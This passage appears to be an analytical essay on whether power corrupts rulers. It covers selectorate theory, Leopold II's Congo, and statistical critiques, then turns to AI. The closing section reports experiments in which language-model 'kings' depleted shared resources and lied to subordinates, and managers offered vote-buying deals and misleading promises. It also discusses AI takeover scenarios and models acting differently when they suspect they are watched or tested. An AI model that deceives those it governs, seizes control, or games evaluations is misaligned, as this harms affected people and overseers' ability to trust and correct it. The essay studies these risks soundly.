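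Fear also explains some cruelty, since a ruler who might be murdered has reason to strike first. But Marcus responded to a real rebellion with leniency, while Stalin killed hundreds of thousands of people when he had no comparable rival. Rulers' character and beliefs therefore also affect how they respond to danger.

The best ancient testimony that a ruler's character changed concerns Marcus's son Commodus, who became sole emperor in 180, aged 18. Dio, who was a senator during Commodus's reign and hated it, had little reason to make excuses for him. Yet he wrote that Commodus was not naturally wicked, and that bad companions led him into cruel habits that became second nature. Early in the reign, Commodus's sister also arranged an attempt to assassinate him, and after surviving it he killed many people he suspected. Power gave Commodus flatterers, enemies and the means to kill, and Dio's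 account can't show whether power would have changed him without these.

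## Do institutions explain rulers' conduct better than psychology?

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he supported public works and laws to protect workers. In the Congo his officials forced people to collect rubber, and soldiers beat, mutilated or killed those who brought in too little. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2007) argues that institutions explain the contrast better than character does, since the same man ruled both countries at once. Leopold needed the support of many people in Belgium but very few in the Congo.

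Institutions seem to explain better than psychology why some governments look after their people and others rob them, but they explain less about why unconstrained rulers differ from one another.

### Leopold's two countries

Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, according to Bueno de Mesquita's figures, but Belgium was still more democratic than most of Europe. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large road and railway building programme to reduce unemployment. An 1889 law that he supported barred children under 12 from employment and limited older children to 12 hours a day.

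In the Congo, no parliament or law restrained Leopold II, and he never went there. His private army, the Force Publique, paid its men low wages plus commission. They also earned rewards for killing rebels, which they proved by cutting off hands, so some mutilated villagers, including children, to raise their count. A Danish missionary reported that an official had promised soldiers a shorter term of service if they brought in many hands. As many as ten million people may have died, many of them from disease and hunger, though nobody had counted the population beforehand.

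Other differences between the two countries could also explain Leopold's conduct. Many Europeans, including his agents, regarded Africans as inferior. He never had to see the people he was harming, and according to Magee and Smith's theory, that distance alone would reduce his concern for them. The economies also differed. Soldiers could force people to gather wild rubber, but Belgian factories needed skilled workers who would keep coming to work.

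To test whether racism explains Leopold's conduct, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu, who later ruled the same territory. Mobutu also depended on a small group of supporters, stole on an enormous scale and presided over more torture than was usual in Africa. Racism therefore isn't necessary to explain theft and repression. But Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions. Racism and forced labour could still explain much of that difference.

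The change of government in 1908 is a better comparison. An international campaign forced Leopold to hand the Congo over to the Belgian state. The new rulers were still European and distant, and they still wanted rubber, but they answered to a parliament. Bueno de Mesquita considers their rule a significant improvement, though bad by present standards. This supports the institutional explanation, although foreign critics were now watching and competition from Asian plantations soon made wild rubber much less valuable.

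The Belgian half of the example is weaker. Leopold had inherited his throne, so voters couldn't remove him, though he depended on ministers who needed votes. The constitution may have limited his opportunities to do harm without giving him any reason to please the public. He may also deserve less credit for the reforms than Bueno de Mesquita gives him. Belgium extended the vote to all men in 1893, for instance, after a general strike. Bueno de Mesquita also cites energy use as evidence that Leopold strengthened Belgium's economic growth, but his printed equation implies that energy use grew only about half as fast during Leopold's reign as in the other years he studied.

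Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold showed his real character in the Congo, because there he could choose how to rule. This makes character part of the explanation, since institutions allowed Leopold to do what he wanted, and he wanted money. Leopold's case shows that one man can behave very differently under different institutions, but it doesn't show how another man would have ruled the Congo.

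### Selectorate theory

The example illustrates selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every leader wants first to stay in power and second to control as much money as possible. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

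Democracies have a large selectorate and a fairly large winning coalition. According to *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, a leader in a two-party parliamentary system may need only about a quarter of the selectorate, since half the voters in half the constituencies can be enough. Juntas and traditional monarchies have a small selectorate and a small coalition. In a dictatorship with rigged elections, millions may have a formal vote, but the leader depends on a few generals and police chiefs.

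Leaders keep their coalitions together with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, and private goods, such as an import monopoly for a general's brother, which go only to supporters. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows because the leader has to reward more people, while a water supply costs the same however many supporters drink from it. Leaders with small coalitions therefore rely on private goods, and leaders with large coalitions rely on public goods.

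The size of the selectorate affects how loyal supporters are. A general who helps a challenger take power can't be sure the new leader will keep him. If the new leader needs ten supporters and can choose them from a thousand people, the general's chance of being chosen may be only 1%. The fewer supporters a leader needs compared with the size of the selectorate, the more those supporters risk by changing sides, and the less the leader has to pay them.

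A simplified case shows how these incentives work. Suppose each supporter values g units of public goods and z units of private goods at

√g + √z

so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A unit of public goods costs 100. A unit of private goods costs 1, but the leader has to give one to each of W supporters. The government has 1,100 to spend, so a leader who spends it all faces the limit

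100g + Wz = 1,100

The best offer to supporters is the one at which the last coin spent on public goods adds as much value as the last coin spent on private goods:

1/(2√g × 100) = 1/(2√z × W)

This gives g/z = (W/100)², so W/(W + 100) of the spending goes to public goods. The share is 9% when W = 10 and 91% when W = 1,000.

Now suppose that a challenger promises to spend the whole budget in this way. With W = 10, he would provide 1 unit of public goods and give each supporter 100 units of private goods, which is worth 1 + 10 = 11 to a member of his coalition. But a person who supports the present leader has only a W/S chance of joining that coalition, and otherwise gets just the public goods. If W/S = 1/2, changing sides is worth on average

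1 + (1/2 × 10) = 6

The present leader can guarantee his supporters their places, so he only has to match 6. The value of the best offer rises with the square root of spending, so this costs him

(6/11)² × 1,100 ≈ 327

and he keeps about 773. With W = 1,000 and W/S still 1/2, private goods are such a small part of the offer that supporters risk little by leaving. The leader has to spend about 1,002 and keeps only 98. The table adds two cases in which the selectorate is larger.

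| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Spent on public goods | Kept by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 773 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 1,064 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 911 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 843 | 173 |

In this calculation, the leader's character affects only what he does with the money he keeps. In the first row, a greedy leader can spend that 773 on palaces, while a public-spirited one could put it all into public goods, raising public spending from 30 to 803 without paying his supporters any less. In the third row, the same choice would raise public spending only from 911 to 1,009. The theory therefore implies that a leader's character matters most when he needs few supporters. This fits the finding that leaders' deaths affected economic growth in autocracies but not in democracies.

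Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China, use their spare money well. He thinks that most don't care enough about the public to do so, and that others, such as Mao, meant well but had disastrous ideas. These claims about rulers' motives and judgement can't be derived from the theory itself.

### Getting worse without changing

Selectorate theory can also explain why a ruler might behave worse over time even if his character stayed the same. A new autocrat hasn't yet shown his supporters that he can reward them, so in his first year or two he is more likely to lose power than a new democratic leader is. If he survives, he becomes safer than a democratic leader. Bueno de Mesquita argues that autocrats therefore have reason to govern like democrats at first and can govern as they really want to later. To a historian, it would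 look as though power had corrupted such a ruler.

In the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate couldn't rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added that possibility in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A leader who fears a revolution can provide more public goods so that people have less reason to rebel, or take away freedoms that help them organise. The choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. A government that relies on taxes needs people to keep working, while one that relies on copper or foreign aid can more easily repress them. Smith (2022) adds that leaders should narrow their coalitions when they mainly fear a coup and widen them when they mainly fear a revolt, so on this account a ruler may extend the vote out of fear rather than generosity.

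### Does coalition size predict how leaders govern?

The four researchers tested the theory by comparing many countries over many years. They reported that governments with larger coalitions did better on a long list of outcomes, including health, education and economic growth. Life expectancy was 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in these tests. Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies and tend to be richer, so a fair test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracy and income. The four researchers tried to do this, but they controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size couldn't predict.

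The same mistake could make it seem that being tall helps children read. Taller children are usually older, so a researcher should compare children of the same age. If she instead adjusted only for the part of age that height didn't predict, she would credit height with what children learn as they get older. Clarke and Stone proved that this procedure affects the estimate for coalition size in the same way as leaving democracy out.

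They repeated 70 of the tests with the usual adjustments. The effect of coalition size lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction in 33 of them. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The table gives some results from Clarke and Stone's longer 2006 version, comparing the largest coalitions with the smallest. The last column comes from their standard errors.

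| Outcome | Original difference | Corrected difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 13.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 to 4.0 |
| Illiteracy (percentage points) | −36 | −13 | −16 to −9 |
| Political rights (seven-point scale) | 5.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Government spending (percentage of GDP) | 2.3 | −4.5 | −7.9 to −1.1 |
| Yearly economic growth (percentage points) | 1.7 | −0.5 | −2.1 to 1.1 |

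The differences in health and education remain but are much smaller. Coalition size is not reliably related to growth, and government spending is lower where coalitions are larger, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

If large coalitions are the reason democracy works, adjusting for democracy removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. But the 2003 book claimed that coalition size mattered independently of democracy, so the corrected tests were a fair check on that claim. The dispute matters less for comparing institutions with psychology, because elections and large coalitions are both institutions. A more important limitation is that all these tests are correlational, so another factor could explain the results. For example, citizens who insist on their rights may bring about both democracy and better clinics.

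The measures were also crude. The researchers gave each country a point for each of four conditions it met, such as having a civilian government or competing parties, and used the total to measure W. They based S on whether the country had a legislature and whether it was elected. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, point out that in 1,513 of 12,459 cases these scores made the coalition larger than the selectorate it was supposed to be part of. Clarke and Stone found that W and W/S were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the data couldn't be used to separate the effect of a large coalition from that of weak loyalty.

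Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, the share of voters who had backed a party in the governing coalition. Only two results supported the theory, while ten contradicted it and 17 were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure covers only 20 countries, all democracies, while the theory predicts the largest differences between democracies and autocracies. The measure also counts how many people voted for the government, not how many votes the government needed.

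Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, where they accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than other aspects of democracy did. These tests are better evidence than the original ones, but the 31 outcomes aren't independent checks, because a country that does well on one, such as childhood vaccination, probably also does well on others, such as literacy.

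Later researchers have tried to measure coalitions better. Bormann and colleagues measure a government's winning coalition as the population share of the ethnic groups represented in it, and exclude groups that the state discriminates against from the selectorate. This prevents the winning coalition from exceeding the selectorate, but it can overstate the coalition's size, because a president can appoint one minister from a large ethnic group without needing that group's support. They tested their measure on the claim that governments with small coalitions receive more foreign aid, so their results provide little evidence about how those governments treat their people.

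Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built another measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. They tested how well it fit 30 measures of policy, compared with eight standard ways of classifying governments. Their indicator generally fit better, including among autocracies alone and among democracies alone. This helps answer the objection that coalition size is just another name for democracy. But two of the theory's creators designed the indicator, and a better fit doesn't show that changing the size of a coalition would change how a leader governs.

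### Who the supporters are

In *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, Gallagher and Hanson (2013) think selectorate theory predicts too little variety among autocracies. By its logic, communist countries should all resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite does little for everyone else. Yet China and Vietnam greatly reduced poverty under communist rule, and South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew quickly while small elites dominated their politics. Gallagher and Hanson also cite research in which autocracies had both the best and the worst economic records.

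They give two reasons. The first is that the theory treats schools, roads and freedom of speech as a single bundle of public goods. It therefore assumes that a ruler who fears a revolt must increase or reduce them all together, but many real autocrats build clinics while closing newspapers.

The second is that the theory assumes all members of the selectorate want the same things, so it doesn't matter which of them support the leader. But ten mine owners may want cheap, obedient labourers, while ten factory owners want workers who can read instructions. Two leaders with equally small coalitions could then run very different countries.

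Like Leopold, Chiang Kai-shek ruled two places, China for about 20 years and then Taiwan for about 25. His coalition was narrow in both, but he carried out extensive land reform only in Taiwan. One plausible reason is that landlords had been among his supporters on the mainland, while Taiwan's landlords were not. He may also have learned from losing China to communists who had promised land to the peasants. Neither explanation requires him to have become kinder, and his government imprisoned and executed many opponents in Taiwan.

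In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson add that when an autocracy has no working rules for replacing its leader, it may be unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. They call the theory a blunt instrument for understanding such governments. That seems fair, since the theory helps explain why dictators steal more than prime ministers do but is less useful for explaining why one dictator builds schools and another doesn't.

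### Changing the rules in a laboratory

Experiments can vary the rules for choosing a leader while keeping everything else the same. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015) describes one in which leaders won money in a game against other groups, divided it within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters mostly spent their winnings on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to pay particular people. Differences in culture or wealth between countries can't explain this result, but the leaders held power only in a laboratory game.

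Leaders might also behave better because they know their power may end. In *A Simple Twist of Fate*, Fatas describes an experiment that helps test this, in which a policymaker decided how to share a common fund. In some groups citizens could vote the policymaker out, and in others chance decided. Citizens received more when they could vote, and the increase was larger when they voted against a policymaker than when they voted for a candidate. So the policymakers seem to have responded to being judged, and not just to the possibility of losing their position.

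Elections can also work by putting different people in charge. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that groups that elected a leader contributed fully to a public good, mainly because they chose leaders who were inclined to help others and replaced those who didn't get everyone to contribute in full. The institution worked largely through the leaders' character in these groups, so evidence that elections improve government doesn't show that psychology is unimportant. Hamman and colleagues also sometimes saw a bare majority exploit everyone else, as selectorate theory would predict.

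### What incentives leave unexplained

Some cruelty harms a ruler's own interests more than it helps them. Leopold expected to own the Congo for decades, so he had good reason to keep its workers alive. His agents' incentives explain part of the killing, because they earned commission immediately and had no long-term stake in the country. But Leopold received reports of atrocities for years and did not replace the system that caused them.

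Nazi Germany is a clearer example. In September 1942 the commander of the German army in occupied Poland warned that removing Jewish workers was damaging war production. He soon lost his command, and the SS went on deporting Jews to be killed, even though this deprived Germany of workers during a war it needed to win. The murders are easier to explain by its leaders' beliefs, as Harff argues, than by their need to stay in power.

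Supporters of the incentive theory can usually find some advantage in an act of cruelty. Léon Rom, an officer in the Force Publique, reportedly decorated the edge of his flower bed with more than 20 human heads. This may have frightened people into collecting more rubber, or Rom may have enjoyed it. If every cruel act counts as useful intimidation, no cruel act can be evidence against the theory. Guinote's account of power has the same weakness.

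Institutions also don't easily explain why some rulers restrain themselves when nobody forces them to. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who can choose their institutions will always prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. But in 1998 King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan gave parliament the power to remove him, and in 2006 he abdicated before the country's first general election, although many of his subjects wanted him to keep ruling. He may have feared a rebellion like the one in nearby Nepal, but he faced no comparable threat at home. He wasn't restrained towards everyone, though, as his government had driven tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking people out of the country around 1990.

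The incentive theory also starts from a psychological assumption, that leaders want power and money. This is a reasonable simplification for most politicians, but it can't explain why a leader would give up power he could have kept, or why some diplomats parked legally when nobody could fine them. It also leaves open why leaders want power so much, and whether having it makes them want it more.

### Telling the explanations apart

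A ruler may behave badly because of incentives, because power changed him, or because he was always like that. These explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change.

| What happens | Incentives | Power changed him | He was always like that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court gains the power to punish him | He behaves better at once | He improves slowly, if at all | He improves only if he cares about the punishment |
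| He moves to a job with little power | He behaves like others in that job | He behaves worse than before he ruled | He behaves as he did before he ruled |
| Someone else takes over with the same powers | Little changes | The successor gradually gets worse | Conduct may change a lot |

The best evidence on the first row favours incentives, since diplomats in New York stopped accumulating unpaid parking tickets soon after the city was allowed to take away their number plates. If lawlessness had become part of their character, they would probably have taken longer to change. But parking violations are minor, and a habit of ordering executions may be harder to break.

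There is little evidence on the second. Leopold continued to support reforms in Belgium after he acquired the Congo, which is weak evidence that absolute power had not made him callous towards everyone. But Belgium's constitution would have limited the harm he could do there even if it had. A better test would measure people's generosity, give a random half of them real control over others for several weeks, take it away, and then measure everyone's generosity again. If the people who had held power were still less generous than the others, incentives could not easily explain the difference, since everyone would face the same ones. Most experiments on power end while participants still have it.

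Economic growth changed after autocrats died, which is evidence against the idea that institutions determine everything. However, these changes may reflect leaders' competence rather than their kindness.

A ruler's good behaviour is hard to interpret while he can still gain from it. In a mathematical model by Gilli and Li (2021), a dictator may be good or bad and his supporters can't be sure which, so a bad dictator has a reason to imitate a good one. If his supporters already know what he is like, he gains nothing by pretending, so better information can lead him to behave worse. Researchers could therefore learn most about character by following autocrats as they become secure. A ruler who had only been pretending should behave worse once he no longer needs to impress anyone, but so should one whom power has corrupted. Rulers who continue to treat people well are better evidence of character,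 because neither incentives nor corruption easily explains their conduct.

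## What does the human evidence imply for AI systems that gain power?

Some people treat others well even when nobody can punish them, so minds can learn restraint that doesn't depend on fear of punishment. But people learn it while they depend on one another, and a very powerful AI system might not depend on anyone. Researchers have begun to test language models, AI systems trained largely on human writing, by putting them in charge of others in games. Many of the models took more than a shared resource could sustain, and most misled those below them when they had the chance. Games are weak evidence of how models would use real power, though, especially if a model can detect that it is in a game.

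### Can AI systems learn to care as people do?

Some AI researchers find the way humans develop values encouraging. They argue that evolution produced brains that learn, and that people come to care about particular others during their lives rather than being born with that concern. Most people come to care about someone, and some come to care about animals, which have almost no power over them. If researchers could work out how this happens, they might be able to train AI systems to care about people in a similar way.

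The argument doesn't require humans to be especially good. The principles that keep birds in the air also apply to cargo planes, which can carry far more than any bird. Likewise, understanding why some vegans care about pigs might help engineers produce stronger and more reliable concern in a machine.

Critics reply that people usually have roughly similar amounts of power. A child who hits others gets hit back or loses her friends. People treat animals, which can't retaliate in this way, much worse than they treat one another. Someone who had absolute power from birth, and could always end a conflict by destroying his opponents, might never learn to care about anyone. If Boehm is right that human restraint developed in groups that punished bullies, the human example is weak evidence about how an agent that nobody can punish would behave.

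This objection weakens the argument without refuting it. Vegans give something up for animals that can't reward them, and some diplomats in New York parked legally when the city couldn't make them pay fines. But vegans and diplomats grew up among people who rewarded consideration and punished selfishness. Their behavior shows that restraint can continue when it is no longer rewarded, but not that it can develop without dependence on others. AI systems may be in a similar position, because developers can reward and correct a model before it has much power. The model's later conduct would then depend largely on how much of that training lasts once developers can no longer reward or correct it.

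### Is corruption a human trait?

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that an AI system need not share the human tendency to abuse power, which he thinks may have evolved. A man who used power to get more wives, and more meat for his children, would have left more descendants, but he couldn't have won supporters by saying that was his plan. Evolution might therefore have favoured men who sincerely believed they would rule for everyone's good, and whose desires changed once they ruled.

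On this view, people can't trust their own feeling that they should take charge. Yudkowsky recommends a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so seems best for everyone. He wouldn't apply the rule to a society of AI systems that judged consequences accurately. He considers the tendency to be corrupted a specific biological adaptation. In his view, a well-designed "Friendly AI" wouldn't develop it.

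The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and it doesn't fit well with Boehm's evidence that foragers punish domineering men. It also accounts for only one of the reasons powerful people behave badly. Brazil's second-term mayors probably stole more because they had less to lose, which doesn't require an instinct to dominate. An AI system with no desire to dominate could still take people's land, money or electricity because it had another use for those resources and the people couldn't stop it.

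Language models also learn from people more directly than Yudkowsky's argument allows for, because they train on a vast amount of human writing, including memoirs by politicians, court reports about embezzlers and novels about kings. A model could learn from these how powerful people tend to behave and imitate them when it has power, even though it has no ancestors who benefited from abusing power. Developers then train models to be helpful and honest, but that may not remove everything the models learned earlier.

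An AI system could lack both the human tendency to be corrupted by power and human kindness, as a calculator does. Yudkowsky's claim is about a Friendly AI, which has good aims by definition, so it doesn't show that the AI systems developers build will have good aims.

### Takeover by a person or by an AI system

In the essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether it would be worse for an AI system to seize control of the world or for a person to do so with AI's help. He considers both serious risks but leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

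In his view, current models are on average more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers can choose to reward a model only when it appears kind, and they can monitor it more closely than anyone can monitor a child.

But the average person wouldn't seize power over the world, and hopefully the average AI system wouldn't either. Davidson therefore compares the people and systems that would. He thinks researchers know roughly how much human values vary but know much less about the values of future AI systems. If AI systems' values vary more, the systems that seize power could be worse than the people who do, even if AI systems are better on average.

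Suppose that goodness follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. Suppose also that only those who score below −2 would seize power, which is about 2.3% of people and 6.7% of AI systems. The average score in each of these groups is the overall average minus the standard deviation times a fraction, the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the area below it:

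people: 0 − 1 × (0.0540 / 0.0228) ≈ −2.4

AI systems: 1 − 2 × (0.1295 / 0.0668) ≈ −2.9

In this example, AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are worse than their human counterparts.

Davidson thinks this picture overstates the danger from AI. In his view, whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects rules and other people's authority. An AI takeover would mean that developers had failed to teach the system that respect, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might enjoy revenge or cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI system. He also expects an AI system capable of takeover to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the ruler could ask AI for advice.

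He raises several objections himself. Future models may spend most of their training on tasks that a computer grades, such as writing software. This could teach them to make progress and avoid waste without teaching them to be kind. He suggests training them partly in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they treat these people. He also suggests that a human ruler might behave better once secure, because he would have less to gain from hurting anyone. There is limited historical support for this, since Stalin killed far more people after defeating his rivals. One reader added that people who hand control to AI systems may never be able to take it back.

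A deeper problem is that Davidson's evidence of good character comes from models that people can still retrain or switch off. The models may behave well partly for that reason, just as a mayor may be patient with voters because of an upcoming election. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of models in government roles, points out that developers' usual methods for training models to behave well aren't designed for systems with authority over resources and other agents. A model's good behavior in conversation is therefore limited evidence of how it would govern.

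### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker had run with people. Four copies of a language model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In the equal version, each could take up to $30 a round. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended. Otherwise, the remainder doubled, up to a maximum of $120, so the group could take $60 a round without shrinking the pool.

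In the second version, one copy was a boss, who chose after seeing what three workers had taken. In the third, a king chose after three peasants and could take everything they had left. In the fourth, the king also announced the size of the pool to the peasants and could lie about it. In each round, an agent earned

z/3 + R/4

where z is what the agent took and R is what all four left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore earned an agent $1 but cost all four $0.75 each. The taker came out $0.25 ahead, and the group as a whole lost $2.

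Borah tested 11 models, with five runs of each version. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds: equal power | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie | King's average take in round one (third version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | $25.80 |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | $12.60 |
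| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | $28.80 |

For these models, the pool survived in 27 of 30 runs when power was equal and in only 7 of 30 with a king. Most of the models behaved alike under equal power and differed much more as kings, as we would expect if the amplification claim is right. However, five runs of one model are less informative than five different people would be, because Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

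Destroying the pool also reduced the king's own earnings. Suppose each peasant takes $15 a round, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns $25, and the game ends. If he takes nothing, he earns $18.75 in each of 12 rounds, or $225. The groups ruled by GPT-4o-mini earned about $42 in total, while those ruled by GPT-4o earned about $953 and shared it almost equally. In a separate test, the six models chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab at least 92% of the time. The destructive kings could therefore identify the better strategy when asked but didn't follow it in the game, which looks more like bad judgement than effective selfishness.

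The restrained kings weren't necessarily kind either. In the runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little at first and a large share in the final round. A patient but selfish king would do the same, protecting the pool until he no longer needed it.

The kings weren't responsible for every collapse. GPT-5's subordinates took more than a sustainable share 8% of the time under a boss and 64% of the time under a king. In some of their written reasoning, they treated cooperation as futile when the king could take whatever they left.

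To test whether the models were imitating kings in stories, Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still preserved it. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that models copy powerful characters from their training data, though the situation alone might prompt the same imitation.

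When kings could lie about the size of the pool, they did in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama lied in every round. Most kings announced less than the true amount, which would encourage the peasants to take less and leave more for the king.

Two people then read samples of the models' written reasoning and judged whether each was prosocial or self-interested. GPT-4o's reasoning was prosocial in 90% of samples when it played an ordinary king and 50% when it played a king who could lie. For GPT-5, the share fell from 25% to zero. Borah concludes that subordinates generally reason more prosocially than leaders, but o3's reasoning was prosocial more often as a boss (83%) than as a worker (68%). Each figure comes from only about ten samples.

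It is hard to say how closely the models resembled people. Borah reports that 19 human kings took $18.16 on average, almost the same as GPT-4o in its first round. But the people played only one round and had no future income to protect, so the models' last round would be a fairer comparison.

The human figures may also be misleading. Borah lists the three human peasants as leaving $13.41 between them, but they could take at most $90 of the $120, so they must have left at least $30. The figure makes sense if it is the amount each peasant left from the $30 he could have taken. If the figure for human kings likewise counts only what they took beyond $30, the kings took about $48 in total, and GPT-4o was much more restrained.

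### Language models as managers

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied models in a game with elections. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally. Each token contributed returned 0.32 tokens to its contributor, so an agent earned more by keeping its tokens, but the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. A manager could see each contribution and fine or reward the other agents. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds.

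In one comparison, the manager was either unpaid or earned a salary of five tokens a round. In another, either everyone could see whom the manager had punished or the punishments were anonymous.

| Model | Private deals offered per 100 turns: unpaid manager | Paid manager | Misleading promises: public punishment | Anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
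| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |

In most of the deals, agents exchanged votes for rewards. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that paying managers encourages political manoeuvring and that most models are less honest with less accountability. The first conclusion is unsurprising, because every agent was instructed to maximise its own earnings and a salary made the manager's job worth more. The second is based on small differences in a few games, with no estimate of how much they vary by chance. The manager could also still see every contribution when punishments were anonymous, so the experiment didn't show what agents do when nobody is watching.

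Managers rarely lost office. Groups made up of one model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in only 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to human leaders who stay in power too long. But the mixed groups were already cooperating almost fully, so they had little reason to replace their manager. The study also didn't compare how a model treats others as a manager and as a worker, so we can't tell from it whether power changed the model's behavior.

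*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether models have learned how rank affects conversation by giving six models roles such as head teacher and teacher, or judge and lawyer. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than others, and four of the six models showed the same pattern. When GPT-4.1 played the superior, words like "I" made up 1.66% of its output, compared with 2.32% when it played the subordinate. People of lower rank also tend to copy their superiors' style more than their superiors copy theirs, but the models showed no reliable difference of that kind.

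Models were also more likely to comply with harmful requests from a superior than from a subordinate. Qwen 2.5 complied 11.5% of the time with a superior and 8.1% with a subordinate. For GPT-5, the rates were 7.4% and 5.2%, and both fell below 0.5% when it was instructed to show no such effect. Vijjini and colleagues didn't measure whether superiors showed less concern for others or cheated more, but their results support the idea that models learn human habits of authority from their training and suggest that clear instructions can suppress some of them.

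### Playing a role and holding power

A model that plays a king controls nothing outside the game. The peasants are copies of the same model, and the dollars buy nothing. Experiments that ask people to recall a time they had power don't give them real power either. Someone who bankrupts his family at a board game isn't necessarily greedy, and a model may likewise play ruthlessly because it thinks the game requires it.

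Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had language models play the dictator game and found that the models often strongly preferred fair divisions. But their choices depended significantly on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A fair division under one system prompt therefore doesn't show how the same model would behave under another.

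Suspicion of being watched or tested makes the evidence even harder to interpret. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models behave differently when their instructions describe them as being observed, and compares this to people changing their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Telling a model that nobody is watching may not solve the problem because, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out, a person told this may suspect that it is untrue or part of a test. The paper describes a design that never mentions observation, so the model has no such claim to doubt. Even then, a model that has learned about AI tests from its training data might recognise an artificial situation.

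A model that recognises a test might behave well to avoid being retrained, or badly because it infers that nobody will get hurt. Either way, its conduct would be weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving models limited authority over real decisions, such as which customers receive refunds, and randomly varying whether customers can appeal to a person. If a model treated customers equally well whether or not they could appeal, it would be harder to attribute its fairness to accountability to customers. Its developers could still retrain it or shut it down, though, and no experiment could safely remove that power.
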